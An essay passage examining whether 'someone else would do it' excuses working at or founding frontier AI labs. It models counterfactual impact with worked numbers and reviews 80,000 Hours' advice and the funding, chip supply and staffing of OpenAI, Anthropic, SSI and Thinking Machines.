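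The job market causes a further problem, because one more worker usually adds part of a job to the field. Suppose each capabilities researcher adds 10 units of risk a year, and a researcher takes a job that would otherwise have gone to someone exactly as good. If hiring her doesn't increase the number of researchers in the field, she adds no risk. If it adds 0.4 of a job, she adds 4 units. If her donations to safety research then remove 3 units, everyone is 1 unit worse off and she fails the condition. If they remove 5, everyone is safer and she passes. MacAskill makes the same point about people who offset more carbon than they emit.

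Donating to a different cause would not satisfy this condition. If she adds to the risk of a global catastrophe and pays for malaria treatment, many of the people she endangers get nothing in return. She has to rely on the side-effect conditions instead. She can easily say she doesn't intend a catastrophe. But if her work adds a one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths is 800. Since MacAskill thinks the good has to exceed the harm by a wide margin, saving 801 people would not be enough.

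She might instead try to do less harm than her replacement, as Schindler did. If she worked slowly on purpose at a lab that watches performance closely, she would probably be fired, and she would have to keep up the constant deception that Glover warned about. She would do better to accept the job openly and be more careful, for instance by reporting a dangerous result that a keener colleague might ignore. Her post would have to give her enough discretion for her caution to matter. Her caution would also have to outweigh any extra speed she brings, which a junior engineer will find hard to show.

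Integrity is a separate reason to refuse such work, but MacAskill argues that it doesn't apply if the person has no deep objection to the work or if the objection rests on a mistake. In his view, a climate campaigner who dislikes oil companies because they harm people should drop the dislike if working for one would help people more. He cites Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but used the money to support Marx. A researcher who fears AI could defend her job the same way if her work and donations made people safer. But she would be relying on her own estimates of risk, which nobody can check, and she would earn more if they favored taking the job. A firm refusal to do certain work protects people from their own mistakes in such estimates, so even a consequentialist can value it.

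MacAskill recognises that colleagues can change a person's values. He suggests that people who plan to donate declare their intentions publicly, or even bind themselves legally to give. These precautions would make an employee of an AI company more likely to donate, but would do little to stop her gradually coming to see the work as harmless.

### Wrongness, blame and repair

People who offer the excuse usually want to escape blame, and they may escape it even if they acted wrongly. If Williams is correct, George would act wrongly by taking the job, but few people would blame him much, given his children and his poor health. A rich researcher with five other offers might do the same thing and deserve more blame, even though the two are equally replaceable.

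Smart, Williams's opponent in the 1973 book, separated the wrongness of an act from blame for it more radically. He held that an act is right if it has the best consequences, and that blaming someone is a further act, to be judged by its own consequences. Blaming a replaceable researcher could therefore be useful even if she had done nothing wrong, because it might discourage others. Williams replied that blame works badly when the people blamed think it is unfair, as they will if they learn that it is only a tool. He also doubted that someone who believed Smart's theory could sincerely blame himself.

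Glover similarly thinks that a person who refuses on principle may deserve admiration even if they chose wrongly. He adds that such refusals can do good that the person didn't consider, because "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". On his view, we can admire a researcher who turns down a job at an AI lab without concluding that everyone in her position should do the same.

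The duty to repair harm is different again, because it can fall on people who did nothing wrong. If Jim shoots one villager to save nineteen, he may have done the right thing, but he would be callous to ignore the dead man's family. The Uehiro post quotes Brooke Allen, who says he spent more than three decades on Wall Street. Allen says the people who turned mortgages into securities would have to give "more than they have ever made" to charity to undo the harm they caused.

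Using counterfactual impact alone to decide who owes compensation gives an unacceptable result. Suppose ten engineers build a system that does $10 million of damage, and an equally good replacement was available for each. If each engineer owes only for the difference she made, none of them owes anything, and the victims bear the whole loss. If the engineers split the bill equally, each owes $1 million. There may be fairer ways to divide it, and the company should probably pay before its staff do. But the people who did the work and took salaries for it have a stronger duty to help than the applicants who would have done the same work but weren't hired.

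## Whether the next applicant would do the same work

Anyone who thinks a job at an AI lab is wrong in itself can turn it down without asking who else applied. But most people who consider these jobs care how much difference they would make, so they need some idea of what would happen if they turned the job down. 80,000 Hours has advised such people for more than a decade and has changed its mind about how to answer that question.

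### The advice that 80,000 Hours withdrew

In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes told people to compare themselves with whoever would otherwise get the job, and suggested the difference was typically close to zero. It used this argument to partly defend taking potentially harmful jobs in order to donate money, build skills or gain a platform for advocacy. In 2015 Todd withdrew this simple version of the argument and apologised.

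He gave three reasons for expecting a larger difference. If someone turns down a skilled job, the employer may not find anybody else at the same salary, leaving the post empty. If she accepts, she was presumably the employer's first choice, so she will probably do the work better than the runner-up, sometimes much better. The runner-up is then free to work somewhere else.

Todd apologised because he worried that the argument had put some people off jobs at excellent organisations, including 80,000 Hours. He had known for some time that people were misusing the argument, but delayed saying so because he wanted to publish a fuller analysis first.

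Todd also said that judging a job only by its gross contribution is a mistake in principle, but that people who only partly account for counterfactuals can end up further from the truth. He concluded that it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability at all.

He advised people to research their own case, for example by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, or to rely on things that are easier to judge, such as their fit for the job and what they would learn from it. Asking is sensible, but an employer trying to recruit someone has an obvious reason to say that person is hard to replace.

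### One job with numbers

Suppose a lab offers Dana a research post in which she would do 10 units of work a year. The next candidate, Eli, would do 8. If Dana declines, there is a 30% chance that the lab hires nobody. If she accepts, Eli does 4 units of similar work at another lab.

If the post would have stayed empty, Dana adds 10 units. If Eli would have taken it, she adds her own 10 and the 4 that he now does elsewhere, but the lab loses the 8 he would have done there, which leaves 6. Her expected effect is

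0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (10 + 4 − 8) = 3 + 4.2 = 7.2

Comparing Dana only with Eli, as 80,000 Hours once recommended, gives 2. Ignoring counterfactuals gives 10. Both figures are wrong, but 10 is closer.

The sum is easier to vary in another form. If *y* is Dana's output, *n* the next candidate's output in the same post, *d* what that candidate does elsewhere if displaced, and *p* the chance that the post would have stayed empty, then

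added work = y − (1 − p) × (n − d)

So Dana should start from her own output and subtract only the work that Eli would have done in the post beyond what he does elsewhere, scaled by the chance that he would have got the job. These are the results of changing the starting numbers:

| Change | Units Dana adds |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 |
| The lab would certainly have hired Eli (p = 0) | 6.0 |
| The post is twice as likely to stay empty (p = 0.6) | 8.4 |
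| Eli is exactly as good as Dana (n = 10) | 5.8 |
| Eli is much weaker (n = 5) | 9.3 |
| Eli leaves the field (d = 0) | 4.4 |
| Eli does just as much elsewhere (d = 8) | 10.0 |
| The lab would certainly have hired Eli, he is just as good, and he leaves the field | 0 |

Changing one number at a time never brings the result near zero. Dana makes no difference only if the lab is certain to fill the post, the person it hires would be just as good, and that person would otherwise do nothing in the field. An applicant might reasonably believe one or two of these things, but people who say "someone else would do it" are usually assuming all three.

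What Eli does next matters more than anything else in the table, and Dana is unlikely to find out. The 4 units for his work elsewhere should also be net of any work lost when he displaces someone else. If he takes a post from someone who then leaves AI, he may add only 1 unit to the field, and Dana's effect falls to 5.1. The labour-market estimates in an earlier section provide a check. If an extra engineer adds about half a job to the field, Dana's effect should be near 5, so Eli's net contribution elsewhere is a little under 1 unit. That conflicts with the 4 units, so anyone who believes both figures has reason to revise one.

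Interviews are unreliable, so being the first choice is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Dana would do 2 units more than Eli and a 40 per cent chance that she would do 1 unit less. On average she would then do only 0.8 units more than Eli, and her effect would fall from 7.2 to about 6.4. Most of the effect remains even when a lab chooses almost at random.

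What Dana would do otherwise matters too. If she already works at a competitor, where her presence adds 6.5 units to the field, moving adds only 0.7. (This counts research output only. The two labs may treat the results very differently.)

### What it now tells people about AI labs

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) responds to applicants who argue that taking a slightly harmful job won't matter because so many other people want these jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks this argument "isn't that strong".

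80,000 Hours gives reasons that partly repeat Todd's. Someone who gets an offer has some reason to think she would do the work better than the next person, and doing it better is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so extra applicants lead to more work getting done. 80,000 Hours also thinks there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself even if it would happen either way, which is close to the position of the philosophers who reject the excuse.

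It adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. On its own this is a poor reason, because something can be both important and hard to estimate, but the table supports the same advice. Excluding the extreme last row, the results range from 4.4 to 10, a factor of little more than two. Dana is probably far less certain whether the work is harmful at all, so she would learn more by looking into that than by trying to work out where Eli would go.

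80,000 Hours has become somewhat more cautious about these jobs. The advantages listed in its *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, a summary of the 2023 version, included many roles' high potential to reduce the risks from AI and the possibility that staff might shape a lab's approach to governance. The updated list says some roles have this potential. It also warns that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining.

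80,000 Hours' current advice depends mainly on the role. It thinks jobs in safety research, governance, safe release policies or model security can be among the most valuable anywhere, even at a company that makes things worse overall. But it says the vast majority of jobs at these companies, including engineering, sales, recruitment and communications, mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress. It recommends avoiding those jobs unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it.

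#### What the experts said

80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI should take roles that advance capabilities. Eleven answered, and *Anonymous advice* gives their replies in full. They disagreed about how much difference one person makes.

One respondent thought that one more person working on AI capabilities would make very little difference, because companies already spend billions on capabilities and about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase the total by a 6,000th. Another agreed that one engineer's effect is usually small and easy to outweigh. But a third respondent said that talent in the field is extremely concentrated and that the top researchers are each responsible for a lot of the progress.

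If a year's progress were divided equally among 6,000 researchers, each would account for about an hour and a half of it. If the best fifth do 80 per cent of the work, each of them accounts for nearly six hours, and each of the others for about 22 minutes. But most of the conference's authors don't build frontier models, so they are the wrong group to count. If only 1,000 people can build them, as the recruiter cited earlier guessed, the average is almost nine hours.

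Those figures assume that nobody replaces the person who stays out. Terence Coelho asked a better question in a forum comment: how many of the best researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of progress over the next year, if their employers could hire replacements immediately? A small number would mean that the best researchers are hard to replace, even if the labs could easily fill an average vacancy.

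Whether an hour and a half is negligible depends on the stakes. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, preventing 80 million expected deaths. A 6,000th of that is about 13,000 deaths, though the benefits of having AI sooner would offset some or all of them. The respondent who offered the figure believed that speeding things up at that point reduced safety only slightly, and relied on this belief at least as much as on the count of 6,000 authors. The respondent also said that the argument does not apply to "big actors, like significant labs or funders".

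Several of the experts distinguished between junior and senior posts, though not always in the same way. One thought that the skills a junior employee gains probably outweigh the harm she does, whereas someone who raises money for a lab or publicises its results can speed up the field a great deal while learning little that is useful for safety. Another thought that people who would lobby for work on AI risk should take very senior capabilities roles but not junior ones. A senior employee has more influence over safety and also does more to make the company succeed, so she is harder to replace in both respects.

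One person replied that if a researcher had a stroke of genius that would bring human-level AI forward by six months, telling her employer would probably be harmful, but she would have some discretion over whether to do so. In principle, she could then take the post without doing everything Eli would do in it. But she would have to withhold her best work from the employer paying for it, and recognise which idea would bring AI forward by six months before she had tested it.

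### Capabilities roles and safety roles

So far, Dana and Eli have been doing the same kind of work. Now suppose that Dana's offer is for a safety role and that Eli, if he doesn't get it, takes a capabilities role at another lab. With the starting numbers, Dana adds 4.4 units of safety work (10 − 0.7 × 8) and, through Eli, 2.8 units of capabilities work (0.7 × 4). If a unit of capabilities work does as much harm as a unit of safety work does good, Eli's new job cancels nearly two thirds of the benefit.

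The reverse can also happen. If Dana takes a capabilities role and Eli goes into safety research instead, she adds 4.4 units of harm and he adds 2.8 units of good. She should not take much comfort from this unless she has some reason to think that the people competing for her job would work on safety if they didn't get it.

Many people who defend jobs at AI labs say that someone else would do the harmful part of the work but not the good part. One commenter argued this way in reply to Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post opposing even safety jobs at the leading labs. He wrote that if a safety-minded person turns down a safety job, someone less skilled and less motivated will take it. He then defended capabilities jobs by saying that someone else would do the work "just about as well", but without the same beliefs about safety.

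Those two claims need different assumptions about the next applicant. If labs usually hire the best candidate, the runner-up is weaker in both jobs, and a safety-minded engineer speeds up capabilities more than her replacement would. If the runner-up is about as skilled, turning down a safety job also sets safety back less.

The commenter has one good reason for treating skill and beliefs differently. Labs test applicants for skill, so the top two candidates for an engineering job are likely to be close in ability. Labs may not test for worry about catastrophe, so the runner-up could be much more or much less worried than the person hired. That difference would matter if, for instance, somebody had to report a dangerous test result.

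Suppose Dana has a 5 per cent chance of ever seeing such a result. She would report it with probability 0.9 and Eli with probability 0.5, and a report would change the company's decision one time in five. The chance that hiring Dana rather than Eli changes that decision is 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.2, or 1 in 250. That could matter a great deal if the decision might prevent a disaster. But she has to weigh it against the extra acceleration, which happens every year whether or not such a result turns up.

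A lab's safety vacancies might stay open longer than its engineering vacancies, which could also justify different replacement shares. 80,000 Hours says that risk-reducing roles can be very hard to fill because they require a lot of skill and a detailed understanding of the risks. But it also takes high pay and fast hiring as signs that the companies are short of capabilities staff. An applicant would need to compare the two shortages, perhaps by asking how long each team's last vacancy was open and whether the runner-up also got an offer.

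Her field may also be small. If 6,000 people work on capabilities and 300 on the safety problem she has chosen, her share of the safety work is 20 times as large as her share of capabilities work would be. That ratio measures the size of her contribution, but she still has to ask whether someone else would have filled her place.

The most convincing reason is financial. Several companies are looking for cheaper ways to train models because whoever finds one will profit, so if one researcher doesn't find it, another probably will soon. One of the anonymous experts said that some capabilities work has less counterfactual impact because it closely resembles what others are doing anyway. Far fewer people compete to study a danger when the study costs its sponsor money and earns nothing.

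By the same reasoning, though, profitable safety work is replaceable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers widely regard it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots much more useful. Companies would have wanted models that follow instructions even if nobody had feared a catastrophe. A safety researcher who improves a product could therefore probably be replaced by many others. She is hardest to replace when she does work that her employer has little commercial reason to fund, but she can do that work only as long as the company lets her.

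### Whether to go in

People who worry about AI still disagree sharply over whether to work at frontier companies. Some think nobody should, in any role. Others would accept safety roles but not capabilities roles, and a few think safety-minded people should take almost any job they can get there.

The best case for joining an AI company includes many of its critics' points. A safety researcher can take the job while believing that AI has a substantial chance of destroying humanity, that her employer may be the company that does it, and that no company should have the right to take such a risk. She can also support an international agreement to stop AI development.

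She reasons that refusing would not bring about the agreement. Until there is one, some of the most useful safety work requires access to the newest models and to the people who decide how to train and release them. She could study how a model behaves before it becomes public, help the company publish evidence of danger, or work on the rules it trains the model to follow. Even if the company does more harm than good overall, she is responsible for her own effect on it. If her job adds 5 units of safety and 1 unit of acceleration, the company's other work doesn't change those figures.

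Most people who join an organisation help it do more of what it already does, so she needs a specific reason to think that her post is an exception. "Someone else would build it" may explain why a company doesn't stop on its own, but it isn't such a reason, because the people in sales could say the same.

The best case against joining is that "better me than the next person" works only if she is no better than the next person at making models more powerful, is enough better at safety to affect what the company does, and has nothing more useful to do elsewhere. Critics find the last two conditions especially doubtful. Safety work can now be done at many more places outside the frontier companies, such as government institutes, non-profits and universities, and a researcher good enough for a leading lab could usually get a job at one of these. In the calculation above, these alternatives increase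 what she gives up by accepting.

Ellen opposes safety jobs at the labs for further reasons. He thinks that general methods for containing AI can't catch up while other engineers keep making the models more complex, and that safety techniques help companies turn models into products. He also says that managers under competitive pressure can tell staff to do research they never signed up for, and that staff must comply or lose their jobs. He adds that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

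Replaceability weakens the last of these points more than the others. The commenter replied that companies would still use safety for publicity without her, only slightly less effectively. But if containment is impossible, or if her results mainly improve the product, a weaker safety researcher in her place would do less harm. Ellen draws roughly that conclusion, saying he would rather see less talented people join the labs.

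He also objects to thinking about one applicant at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, he argues, a whole community would see that it might need to restrict the labs' work. Hiring would be directly affected too, because each person who refuses is harder to replace when many others also refuse. Suppose enough people refuse that the chance of Dana's post staying empty rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the next candidate does 6 units of work instead of 8. Her refusal then removes 9.2 units (10 − 0.4 × 2) rather than 7.2.

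In a post, Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed engineering and support roles that helped labs grow commercially, and that many readers would apply without seeing its warnings. 80,000 Hours removed one listing, which had turned out to be more focused on capabilities than it first looked. It defended the rest in a reply, saying that even a non-safety role at a lab can be the best career step for some readers. That may be true of each reader separately, but an organisation that directs hundreds of applicants to the same few companies can't assume that it has no effect on whom they hire.

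#### Learning now and doing good later

Some people take a capabilities role for a few years to learn how frontier models work before moving into safety. They argue that they will do little harm in the meantime because they are replaceable. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions, though it does not claim the reasoning is always wrong.

Suppose Dana could start work on safety today and do 5 units a year. If she spends two years in a capabilities role first, she does 4 units of harm each year and gives up 10 units of safety work, for a total loss of 18 units. If the experience makes her 20 per cent more productive afterwards, she gains 1 unit a year and needs 18 years to make up the loss. If she were completely replaceable in the capabilities role and did no harm there, she would still need 10 years.

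Many people who worry about AI don't expect to have that long. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Todd suggested planning over at least the next five or ten years. The detour makes more sense if it doubles her later output, since she would then break even in under four years, or if nobody would hire her for safety work without it. So an applicant should give the most weight to how much she would learn and whether she could learn it elsewhere, and less to whether she is replaceable.

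She also has to make the move eventually. Todd warned on the podcast that people become more like those they work with, and several of the anonymous experts shared this concern. One of them would not have been surprised if somebody had joined a lab to gain skills, made friends there, and come to believe that the risks were overblown without ever meeting an argument that would have persuaded them at the start.

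This undermines the "better me" defence. Dana's advantage over Eli was that she would report a dangerous result with probability 0.9, against his 0.5. If her colleagues' attitudes lower her probability to 0.7, the chance that she changes the decision halves, to 1 in 500, while she is presumably getting better at building models. If it falls to 0.5, she is no more likely to report a dangerous result than Eli would have been, and she loses the only advantage that justified taking the job.

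Todd's remedies are to judge a company by its record on particular decisions, such as whether it kept a commitment when doing so hurt its interests, to have friends who will challenge you, and to write down in advance what would make you reconsider. Ideally, he said, there would be people concerned about safety at all the top companies, but he was unsure whether enough of them could manage it. He thinks most people who consider a company reckless can't improve it by joining.

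### People who already work there

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a guide to acting on the risks from AI, tells employees of frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". This claim is about influence, while the replaceability argument is usually about output, so both can be true. A lab might easily find another engineer to write the same code but have nobody else whom colleagues or a government would listen to on the same subject.

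The examples of influence that 80,000 Hours gives all come from OpenAI. Employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, and OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. 80,000 Hours says there are dozens of such cases. It doesn't say how many employees raised concerns and achieved nothing, so the list shows that influence is possible but not how likely it is.

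Leung and Kokotajlo also did this work after leaving, and an employee's freedom to speak after she leaves can depend on her contract. Before May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Someone who takes a job partly to be able to warn the public later should find out what she would have to sign and how much money she would lose by refusing.

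Leaving also directly affects the company, often more than never having joined would have. A successor has to learn the code, the unfinished experiments and which colleagues to ask about what. If Dana's employer needs three months to hire Eli and he produces nothing useful for another three, it loses half a year of work even if he eventually matches her.

A group of employees is much harder to replace than any one of its members. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in autumn 2023, staff soon got him reinstated by threatening to leave. OpenAI could have replaced almost any one of them, but not all of them at once. Employees who wanted a slower or safer release could make the same threat, if enough of them agreed.

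The following spring, several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than today's, resigned. They cited a lack of support, and had reportedly not received the computing power the company had publicly promised them. OpenAI then dissolved the team, so no one replaced them in those posts, though some of the team's work may have continued elsewhere in the company.

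## Whether a new lab's money, staff and ideas would have gone elsewhere

A founder, unlike someone hired for a job, has no runner-up, so judging a founder's claim to be replaceable requires asking where the lab's money, staff and ideas would otherwise have gone. OpenAI, which launched in 2015, is unusually well documented because Musk's lawsuit made many of its private emails and notes public. Anthropic followed in 2021. Two younger labs, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines Lab, show how the answers have changed now that investors compete to fund such companies.

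### Who paid, and what else they would have funded

OpenAI (2015) said at its launch that funders had committed $1 billion. They included Musk, Altman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and a non-profit called YC Research. OpenAI (2024) says it received $137 million in cash donations, and TechStory reports that tax filings show none from YC Research. The donated money that OpenAI could have diverted from other uses was therefore about a seventh of the amount pledged.

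Cloud companies also gave Altman's lab credits and discounts on computing. Amazon's were worth $1.8 million, while Microsoft and Google each gave $50 million or more. The lab took Google's support even though Altman had wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to PBS (2026). He would probably have put some money into AI anyway. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) describes him in late 2017 as trying to merge the lab into Tesla, and as intent on building human-level AI there whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI published this account to defend itself in court, so it is partisan. But Musk did recruit the researcher Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI to Tesla, and later started xAI.

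Musk's departure is also a rough test of how easily OpenAI could replace a donor. The Mendocino Voice reports Altman's testimony that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped when he did not get his way, which left the lab very short of cash. OpenAI then tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. That was about two and a half times what Musk had been giving in a year, so other donors more than replaced his contributions, though some of them might have given anyway. The total was still less than half of what the lab thought it needed.

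OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, which raised over $100 million and then $1 billion from Microsoft. Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm was one of the early backers. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that it was the only investment in 20 years for which he sent his investors a letter of apology. It was also twice as large as any other initial investment the firm had made. Although investors enjoy telling stories about their boldest successes, the letter suggests that without OpenAI, the firm's money would probably have gone to ordinary start-ups rather than another AI lab.

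Microsoft is harder to judge. It invested $13 billion in OpenAI over several years, according to Courthouse News. Because it sells cloud computing and competes with Google, it would surely have spent something on AI without OpenAI, but nobody knows how much or how early.

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (Anthropic, 2021). Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million. Moskovitz's foundation and Bankman-Fried's trading firm had both donated to OpenAI in 2018, so two of Anthropic's important early funders had backed AI before.

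Several of Anthropic's early investors were worried about the dangers of AI and probably would not have bought shares in Google instead. Tallinn and Moskovitz might have funded more safety research outside the labs, or something unrelated to AI. An estimate of how much Anthropic sped up the field should therefore count most of its first $704 million as money that AI development would not otherwise have received.

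The case is different for labs founded since 2024. SSI, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion within months and has raised $7 billion in all, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). It has no product. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, which both also funded Thinking Machines, the lab of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. tportal's *Nvidia uložila u startup Mire Murati, morat će kupovati čipove od njih* notes that Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic too. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reports that SSI's backers also include Google's parent company, Alphabet, which builds competing models.

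If SSI had never existed, these investors would still have backed AI, but whether they would have invested as much in it depends on how they set their budgets. A fund that has decided to put $2 billion into AI labs would give SSI's share to other labs, so the replacement share is close to 1. A company with more cash than good uses for it may invest in every lab that looks promising, in which case one more promising lab means more money for AI.

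Funding for AI start-ups does not seem to be a fixed sum. AI start-ups founded since the beginning of 2025 have raised $18.8 billion, according to figures from the data company Dealroom reported by Claw Times, and are on course to beat the $27.9 billion that a similar group of young companies raised the year before. But the total would also grow if investors had first decided to spend more on AI and then looked for founders to fund. Knowing what investors did with the money when a founder turned them down would help show whether new labs attract extra money or take money that would have gone to other AI companies.

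### Chips go to whoever outbids the others

A lab spends much of its money on computing. Anthropic's second funding round came to more than $14 million for each of its about 40 employees, and the company said it would use the money to build large-scale experimental infrastructure. Even if all of that money was new to AI, the chips it paid for might have been used for AI anyway.

Chipmakers can't produce much more this year than they planned last year, since a new factory takes years to build. If a new lab buys chips, other buyers mostly have to go without. But the lab's demand also pushes up the price, which gives chipmakers a reason to expand. The formula for a newly funded job applies here too. Suppose buyers take 1,000 units of chips a year, the demand elasticity is 1, and a new lab wants 10 units.

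| | Supply elasticity | Rise in price | Units other buyers give up | Extra units produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.1 | 0.9% | 9 | 1 |
| After several years | 2 | 0.3% | 3 | 7 |

A founder's claim that "those chips would have gone to someone else" is true of about 90 per cent of the chips at first, but only 30 per cent later on.

The effect of a new lab's chip purchases on frontier research also depends on who would otherwise have used the chips. If a rival lab would have used them, frontier research moves from one company to another, but if a company would have used them to recommend videos, frontier research grows even though the total number of chips stays the same.

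The deals of 2026 suggest that chips are hard to get. When Nvidia invested in SSI in July, Nvidia (2026) presented access to its newest systems, which SSI says will increase its computing power about tenfold, as a central part of the deal. That access would be worth little if anyone with money could buy as many chips as they liked. SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Any Google chips it stops using become available to others, so only the increase in its total use puts new pressure on supply.

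Thinking Machines agreed in March to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, starting the following year. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup* compares this to the output of a nuclear power plant, and cites the Nvidia chief executive's estimate that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion. An order that large competes for chips, electricity and the specialised memory that AI chips need, which only a few companies make. New power plants and memory factories are slow to build, so whichever of the three is scarcest will limit how much extra computing the order adds, though ordering a year or more ahead gives suppliers time to expand.

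The same order shows why the sum a lab raises is a poor guide to the resources it directs. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion by then. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that in September it was in talks for another $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. Together, these sums would pay for less than a sixth of a gigawatt. Somebody else has to finance the rest of the order, and that money should count too if it would not otherwise have gone into AI. Nvidia gets part of its contribution back when the lab pays for chips. If Nvidia could have sold the same chips to a rival lab, its contribution mainly gave Thinking Machines priority over other buyers.

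None of this applied to OpenAI at the beginning. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI has published, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000. Even 5,000 would have made no noticeable difference to the price, and could not have made much difference to the field if what mattered was the quantity of computing. Any effect OpenAI had in those years came from its people and what they chose to try.

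### Staff who would have worked for a competitor

OpenAI hired Sutskever from Google. Without OpenAI, he would probably have stayed there or moved to another well-funded lab, and continued much the same research with far more computing power. He was in demand, since Fortune (2019) reports that OpenAI paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016. Brockman, the lab's first technology chief, had run technology at the payments company Stripe, so hiring him is more likely to have brought someone into AI research who would otherwise have stayed out of it.

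Founders may also start another lab if the first one fails. In November 2017, when OpenAI's leaders were at odds with Musk, Brockman listed their options in order of preference, ending with "us quitting and doing our own thing". So if OpenAI had closed that winter, its two most important technical leaders might have had a new lab running by the spring. Anyone estimating how much difference OpenAI made has to decide whether to imagine a world without the organisation or one in which nobody had these ambitions, which is much further from the real world.

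Nearly all of Anthropic's founding talent came from a single competitor, OpenAI. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counts Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least nine others. Members of the team had worked on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, and on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more data and computing power. If they had stayed, they would presumably have continued that work with OpenAI's computers and Microsoft's money. The replacement share for their labour is therefore high, unless they were about to leave the field.

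But OpenAI then had vacancies. Suppose ten researchers each do 1 unit of work a year at their old lab, and 1.3 units after leaving to found a new one. The new lab produces 13 units a year, but only 3 are additional, so its founders can claim a replacement share of 0.77. Now suppose the old lab fills the ten posts with people from outside the field, who do 0.6 units each. That adds another 6 units, so the founding has added 9 in total and the true replacement share is only 0.31.

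The figure of 1.3 assumes that the founders do better work together than apart. People who start labs often believe this, and it may be true. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that "incredible team spirit and teamwork" had been among the most special things about OpenAI, but he was defending his company in court and was unlikely to say otherwise. It would be better to compare what the same researchers produced before and after they moved, adjusting for the computing power they had in each place.

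The argument is also weaker for Anthropic than for OpenAI. OpenAI brought together people from different employers, but Anthropic's founders were already colleagues, and leaving cut them off from the people who stayed. They could still have gained from agreeing about what to do and from having their own computers. Anthropic's investors paid for a second set, so the two groups no longer had to share OpenAI's.

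The founders of Thinking Machines had plenty of alternatives. Andrew Tulloch has since gone to Meta, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz have returned to OpenAI. Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left by November 2026, some for Meta. If the lab had never existed, these people would most likely have worked at a frontier company throughout. Its founding may even have slowed the field a little by interrupting their work twice.

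Sutskever's case is different because he left OpenAI after a serious conflict with Altman. If he hadn't founded SSI, he probably wouldn't have kept his old job. He might have joined Google or a university, or taken a long break.

### Whether anyone else held the same bet

OpenAI recalls that it first thought progress depended on key ideas from top researchers and that big computing clusters mattered less. Sutskever told Musk the same in February 2016. The lab's early work was on game-playing, robotics and toolkits for other researchers. People often credit the founders with betting early on scaling, the view that much larger models trained on much more data would become far more capable, but they did not hold this view when they founded the lab.

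By June 2017 he had changed his mind. He wrote that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that hundreds of processors could now work together on one experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could manage. He credited this to many different groups, and a month later he named two of them that clearly also knew size mattered. Google had used a hundred times the usual computing power to design an image classifier, and Facebook had found a way to spread the training of an image model over 256 processors with almost no loss of efficiency.

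OpenAI's more unusual choice was to scale up language models. Radical Ventures, a firm that invests in AI, describes the lab as committing fully to an approach that was then unproven. Google had the main ingredients, including the transformer and (by Hinton's account) working chatbots, but it had a search business to protect and less reason to hurry. So others could have pursued the idea, but far fewer were willing to stake a whole company on it. Musk told the founders in 2018 that they were on a path of certain failure relative to Google, and donors gave them half of what they asked for. That is some evidence that nobody was about to fund an identical lab, but not that Google would never have scaled up language models itself.

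When Anthropic started, OpenAI was already funding and developing large language models, so Anthropic could not claim that they would have gone unbuilt without it, though it could claim a distinctive combination of large models with research on understanding and steering them.

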